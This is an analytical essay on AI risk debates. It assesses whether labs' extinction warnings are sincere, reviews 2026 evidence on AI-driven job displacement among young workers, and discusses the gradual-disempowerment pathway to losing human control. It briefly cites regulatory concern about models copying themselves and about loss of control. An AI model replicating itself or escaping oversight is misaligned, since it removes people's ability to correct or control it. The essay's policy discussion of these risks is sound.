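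The blogger Scott Alexander gives more evidence that the warnings are sincere in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half of them saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was discussing the danger in 2013, before his company existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander concludes that the stories of a corporate plot are "clearly false". His evidence makes it very unlikely that the warnings began as marketing, but a company can believe its warnings and still favour the regulations that suit it best.

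That ambiguity also affects *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement published in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies. It says that AI research might soon be automated, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" this work, but does not ask for a pause. Many signatories were ordinary researchers, who might lose money if their employers slowed down. Others were chief scientists or founders, including Amodei.

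Critics suspected that the companies wanted something in return for slowing down. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Sacks told the two companies that they should slow down without asking the government for anything. He wanted product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products do, rather than government approvals. Later in the year Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments, independent audits and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one. Sacks called this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*.

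A company may believe its own warnings and still not stop because, the employees said, each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A company that stopped would lose business, and its rivals could build the dangerous system anyway. A company worried about the danger would therefore ask for rules that bind everyone. But so would a company that only wanted protection from competitors, so readers can't judge a company's motive from the request alone. The details of a proposal are better evidence. For example, rules that apply only to the largest developers would do little to keep small ones out.

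*Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) described AI leaders as a growing political liability with whom Washington was losing patience. If the warnings were a lobbying strategy, it was not going smoothly, though poor results do not rule out that they were one.

### What a motive can prove

Suppose that Ng is right about the companies' motives. How much should that change anyone's estimate of the danger? Bayes' rule gives the effect of a warning on the odds that a danger is real:

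odds after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

If a company is equally likely to issue a warning whether or not the danger is real, the warning is not evidence either way, and the odds of the danger stay the same. The warning would lower those odds only if the company were more likely to warn about a false danger than a real one. Showing that someone profits from a claim therefore removes one reason to believe it, but leaves all the evidence that does not depend on that person's word.

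The same rule applies to people who dismiss the danger. Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at "0%" and suspected that people who warn of one have hidden motives. Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed. LeCun's employer was giving away open models when he attacked rules that might restrict them, and Ng has founded businesses that teach people to work in AI. Ball argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on its future. If so, that is a reason to discount insiders' reassurances as well as their warnings.

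Motives matter more when the question is what a law should contain. A proposed remedy can be bad even if the danger is real, and companies may steer lawmakers towards rules they can easily afford. Supporters of regulation can share this worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

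European legislators have already put both kinds of harm into one law. Recital 110 of the EU's AI Act, part of the preamble that explains the law's purpose, lists the "systemic risks" that the most capable general-purpose models might create. As Constantin pointed out when reporting Ng's Bloomberg interview, these include disinformation, cyberattacks, major accidents and easier access to weapons of mass destruction, as well as problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" and models that make copies of themselves. Regulators still have to divide their staff and money among these risks, so Constantin went too far in writing that Europe had settled the argument. But fear of losing control of AI did not keep the nearer harms out of the law, although the list does not include job displacement.

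## Is job loss the larger risk, and is it a separate one?

For years, Ng used job displacement as his main example of a problem that talk of extinction distracted people from. In 2026, he began telling people not to exaggerate job displacement either.

### Ng's change of emphasis

Ng began *AI Will Not Destroy the Job Market*, his letter at the start of the 8 May 2026 issue of The Batch, with "There will be no AI jobpocalypse." He called stories of large-scale unemployment "irresponsible and damaging". His main evidence was software engineering, which he considered the sector most affected by AI tools. Companies were still hiring engineers in large numbers, and US unemployment was only 4.3 percent. He concluded that AI was creating vastly more jobs than it destroyed. That goes well beyond his evidence, because unemployment can stay low for reasons unrelated to AI.

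Ng thought several groups gained from fear of job loss. AI labs want their technology to sound powerful, and it does if people believe it can replace employees. Companies selling AI tools want customers to compare the price with a salary. Ordinary business software costs roughly $100 to $1,000 per user per year, but $10,000 looks reasonable for a product that does the work of someone earning $100,000. Employers who lay people off would rather blame AI than admit that they hired too many during the pandemic. These motives are plausible, but they don't prove that the fear is unfounded, just as similar motives don't prove that fear of extinction is. Ng has an interest too, since he teaches AI skills for a living and, according to Huxiu, now leads another education venture, LearnVector.

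Ng predicted a "jobapalooza", with many more AI engineering jobs and a healthy job market overall. In October he repeated the message at the NDTV World Summit in New Delhi. IANS's *AI unlikely to cause mass job losses, reskilling will create opportunities* (2026) reported his view that AI could not yet eliminate the vast majority of jobs, and that it often made workers productive enough for businesses to expand and hire more. He wanted schools to prepare people for "the jobs of 2028 and beyond".

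All this may be consistent with what Ng said earlier. He had warned of displacement without predicting mass unemployment, and his remedy was always education. In the letter, he rejected only the idea that the job market would collapse, and he acknowledged that changes to people's work were hard and stressful.

But in 2017 Ng called displacement a "huge problem" and thought the technology industry was hiding job losses. He now thinks the industry exaggerates them. The letter does not mention his proposal to pay unemployed people to study. He seems to have changed his mind about how bad displacement will be, though without contradicting himself outright, and the letter does not explain why.

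### When AI does part of a job

Ng's best argument is his suggestion, in the interview that Huxiu reported, that AI might do 30 to 40 percent of the tasks in many jobs, which would make the remaining 60 percent or so more valuable. When code costs less to produce, for example, companies have more reason to employ someone who knows what to build.

Whether that raises demand for workers depends on how much more customers buy. If a company has 100 programmers who spend 35 percent of their time on tasks that AI can do at almost no cost, it can now produce the same software with 65. To keep all 100 busy, it has to sell about 1.54 times as much (1 ÷ 0.65).

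Economists measure customers' response with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If wages are the company's only cost and it passes the whole saving on to customers, the price falls by 35 percent. With an elasticity of e, the company needs 100 × 0.65^(1 − e) programmers.

| Elasticity of demand | Output (100 before AI) | Programmers needed |
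|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 124 | 81 |
| 1 | 154 | 100 |
| 2 | 237 | 154 |

Employment rises if the elasticity of demand is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. When wages are only part of the cost, the elasticity has to be higher for employment to rise. If wages are half the cost, the price falls by only 17.5 percent, and the company needs more programmers only if the elasticity exceeds about 2.2.

Software may well pass this test, because cheap programming makes many small projects worthwhile that nobody would have paid for before. Tax preparation probably would not, since few people want a second tax return, however cheap it is. Ng told the New Delhi audience that other sectors would follow the same pattern as software, but software is an unusually favourable example.

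The average also doesn't show who does which tasks. AI might do 35 percent of a department's work but most of what its trainees do. The company could then hire more senior staff and hardly any trainees. When the interviewer raised young workers' difficulties, Ng blamed universities for preparing students for the jobs of 2022. Better courses would help some young workers but can't replace the experience that people used to gain by doing routine work.

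### The American evidence up to December 2026

The unemployment rate that Ng cited in May was low enough to rule out mass unemployment at the time. It is a much weaker measure of displacement, because a laid-off designer who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, and someone who gives up looking for work is no longer counted as unemployed.

Layoffs that companies attribute to AI are a more direct measure, but any count of them depends on what companies choose to announce. The count could be too high, for the reason Ng gave about employers who overhired, or too low if other companies don't disclose automation. It also leaves out people who were never hired.

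Those people may be the larger group. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two organisations that work on jobs and skills. The report estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The fall is a count, but the 1.5 million figure assumes that the old trend would have continued. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom might also explain part of the gap, according to the report.

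Ng said in October that software job postings, his favourite indicator, were rising, but IANS reported no figure from him. More postings would be good evidence that AI has not destroyed demand for programmers. But not every posting leads to a hire, and the total doesn't show whether beginners are getting the jobs. The rise may not extend to other countries either. A few days after Ng spoke in New Delhi, CNA's *As AI reshapes entry-level jobs, India's IT industry grapples* (2026) reported that India's biggest IT firms were hiring far fewer new graduates.

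The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from millions of payroll records held by the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used these records in their Stanford study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, and summarised its August revision in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier. About half of the 19 percent gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 19 percent of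 these workers lost their jobs.

Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement across the economy. The gap seemed to come from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from more people leaving. It appeared mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and it persisted when the researchers excluded technology firms and accounted for interest rates and remote work. These findings are consistent with an effect of AI, but the researchers call their results descriptive and do not claim to have shown the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

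Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, give another reason for caution. Using a national survey, they found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. The result was the same when they also counted graduates who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed.

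Both studies can be right. A graduate who hoped to program but works in a restaurant isn't unemployed, but is missing from the payroll count of young programmers. A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), found that new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI started with employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu looked at graduates as a whole, so losses in a few subjects could have been too small to stand out.

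Ng has therefore been right so far about mass unemployment, but his older warning about displacement still has some force. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), from the consultancy McKinsey, estimated that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but that about 11 million workers (range 6 to 16 million) might have to change occupation. Only about one in seven of those workers could move with little or no retraining, and most of the shrinking jobs are badly paid. If these estimates are roughly right, "new skills" accurately describes the remedy but makes the problem sound easier than it is.

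### Amodei's forecast

Dario Amodei expects much worse. In May 2025 he predicted that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (cited in an earlier version of Brynjolfsson et al., 2025). In November 2026 he was still warning of a serious employment crisis within five years (Puri, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*). Two months earlier, Anthropic had outlined three levels of disruption to the US job market, and Jassem (2026) took the headline *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* from that work. One in five would be more than six million jobs on the Burning Glass count of about 32 million, over four times the present gap.

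The evidence so far falls well short of Amodei's figure, but it does not refute his forecast, since his original five years run until 2030 and the Stanford gap is still widening. Steady hiring of experienced engineers does not count against a forecast about entry-level jobs. Ng's forecast is harder to test because he gave no number or date for the jobapalooza. Ng and Amodei disagree mostly about how soon AI will be able to do the rest of a beginner's job, and whether employers will then give beginners other work.

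### How lost jobs could lead to lost control

Ng treated job loss and extinction as competing for attention. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that job loss could lead to something like extinction. It describes people gradually losing influence over the economy, government and culture as AI replaces their labour and judgment, until the loss amounts to an existential catastrophe. In this scenario, nobody has to build a hostile machine, and AI's abilities don't have to leap suddenly.

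The argument's premise is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers, who can leave or strike, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do the work, institutions have less reason to do what people want.

It begins with AI replacing most human labour, and Ng's task argument is the best objection to that. The objection holds only while automation is partial, because people remain valuable and keep their bargaining power as long as they do some necessary work that AI can't do. If AI could do all of a job more cheaply than a person, the company in the earlier example would need no programmers, however much software it sold. Ng thinks AGI is decades away or more. His optimism about jobs therefore depends on the same forecast as much of his optimism about extinction, and if AI develops faster than he expects, he could be wrong about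 both.

People without work would then earn little and pay little tax, so governments would depend mainly on revenue from AI companies. A government could respond by taxing those companies heavily and sharing out the money, or citizens could own shares in them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar pathway, in which people who have lost their jobs cannot afford basic necessities, and recommends ensuring that their needs are met. An income would prevent the poverty but would not restore people's power to withhold their work. Irwin and Brown quote Gene Sperling, a former adviser to three US presidents, who prefers full employment to cash payments partly because "Tighter job markets give workers options."

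Some oil-rich states suggest that governments might stop serving people they no longer need, since rulers who can live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' consent. Norway is a counterexample, as it was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. But pensioners live in societies that depend on other people's labour, and there has never been a democracy in which hardly anyone's work was necessary. Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary who co-founded RAISE US, has a more immediate worry. She told Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, that AI could cause a level of unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy".

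The loss of influence would be an existential catastrophe only if it also became permanent. Kulveit and colleagues think ordinary incentives could drive the process, which would make it hard to stop because a company or country that keeps people in charge may lose to one that does not. The best reply is that a slow process gives people time to react while they still can. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. Mass unemployment might instead bring riots, bans or a financial crisis that halts AI development. Most people losing power is also very different from everyone losing it. If AI systems obeyed a few owners, the outcome could be a lasting tyranny, but some people would still be in control.

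Kulveit and colleagues have described a possible route from job loss to catastrophe, though nobody has good evidence about how likely its later steps are. The route requires AI to replace most labour and leave people with little new work, so eleven million Americans changing occupation would not start it. But the possibility weakens the contrast Ng drew in 2015. He said then that AI would take over work much faster than people could adapt, which, if right, would be the beginning of this route. He now expects plenty of work to remain. If that is right, the route is blocked, but he also loses much of his case for treating jobs as the great danger.

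### What "the real risk" could mean

A harm can be the "real" risk because it is the most likely, the nearest, the most severe or the hardest to undo. The table lists these separately. Its entries for disempowerment are guesses, because no one has measured anything comparable.

| Harm | How likely | How soon | How severe | How reversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job displacement | Probably happening, though AI's share is uncertain | Now | Lost income and careers for those affected | Partly, through new jobs and training |
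| Mass unemployment | Disputed; no sign of it in US figures | Perhaps within five years for Amodei; Ng expects none | Widespread poverty unless governments share the gains | Probably, while voters can still change policy |
| Gradual disempowerment | Unknown | After AI replaces most labour | Up to a permanent loss of human influence | Easier early, perhaps impossible late |
| Extinction through loss of control | From 1 in 10 million per century (Ng) to more than 10 percent by 2070 (Carlsmith, including permanent disempowerment) | Disputed | Everyone dies | Not at all |

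Job displacement is the larger risk in the sense that AI is more likely to cause it in the next few years. Extinction would be far more severe, and whether its expected harm is also larger depends on how probable it is, as the calculations from Ng's and Carlsmith's figures showed. Likelihood alone is not enough to decide which risk deserves more money or attention.

How soon people have to act depends partly on whether they can correct a mistake later. A government that underestimates displacement can expand training or benefits later, though some harm will last, because a graduate who misses the first years of a career may never catch up. Nobody can correct a mistake about extinction. Gradual disempowerment is hard to prevent because the best time to act is while it still looks like an ordinary labour-market problem. The Stanford team now updates its payroll figures every month, and if the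 gap spread from beginners to experienced workers, that would be a reason to worry about disempowerment as well as job loss.
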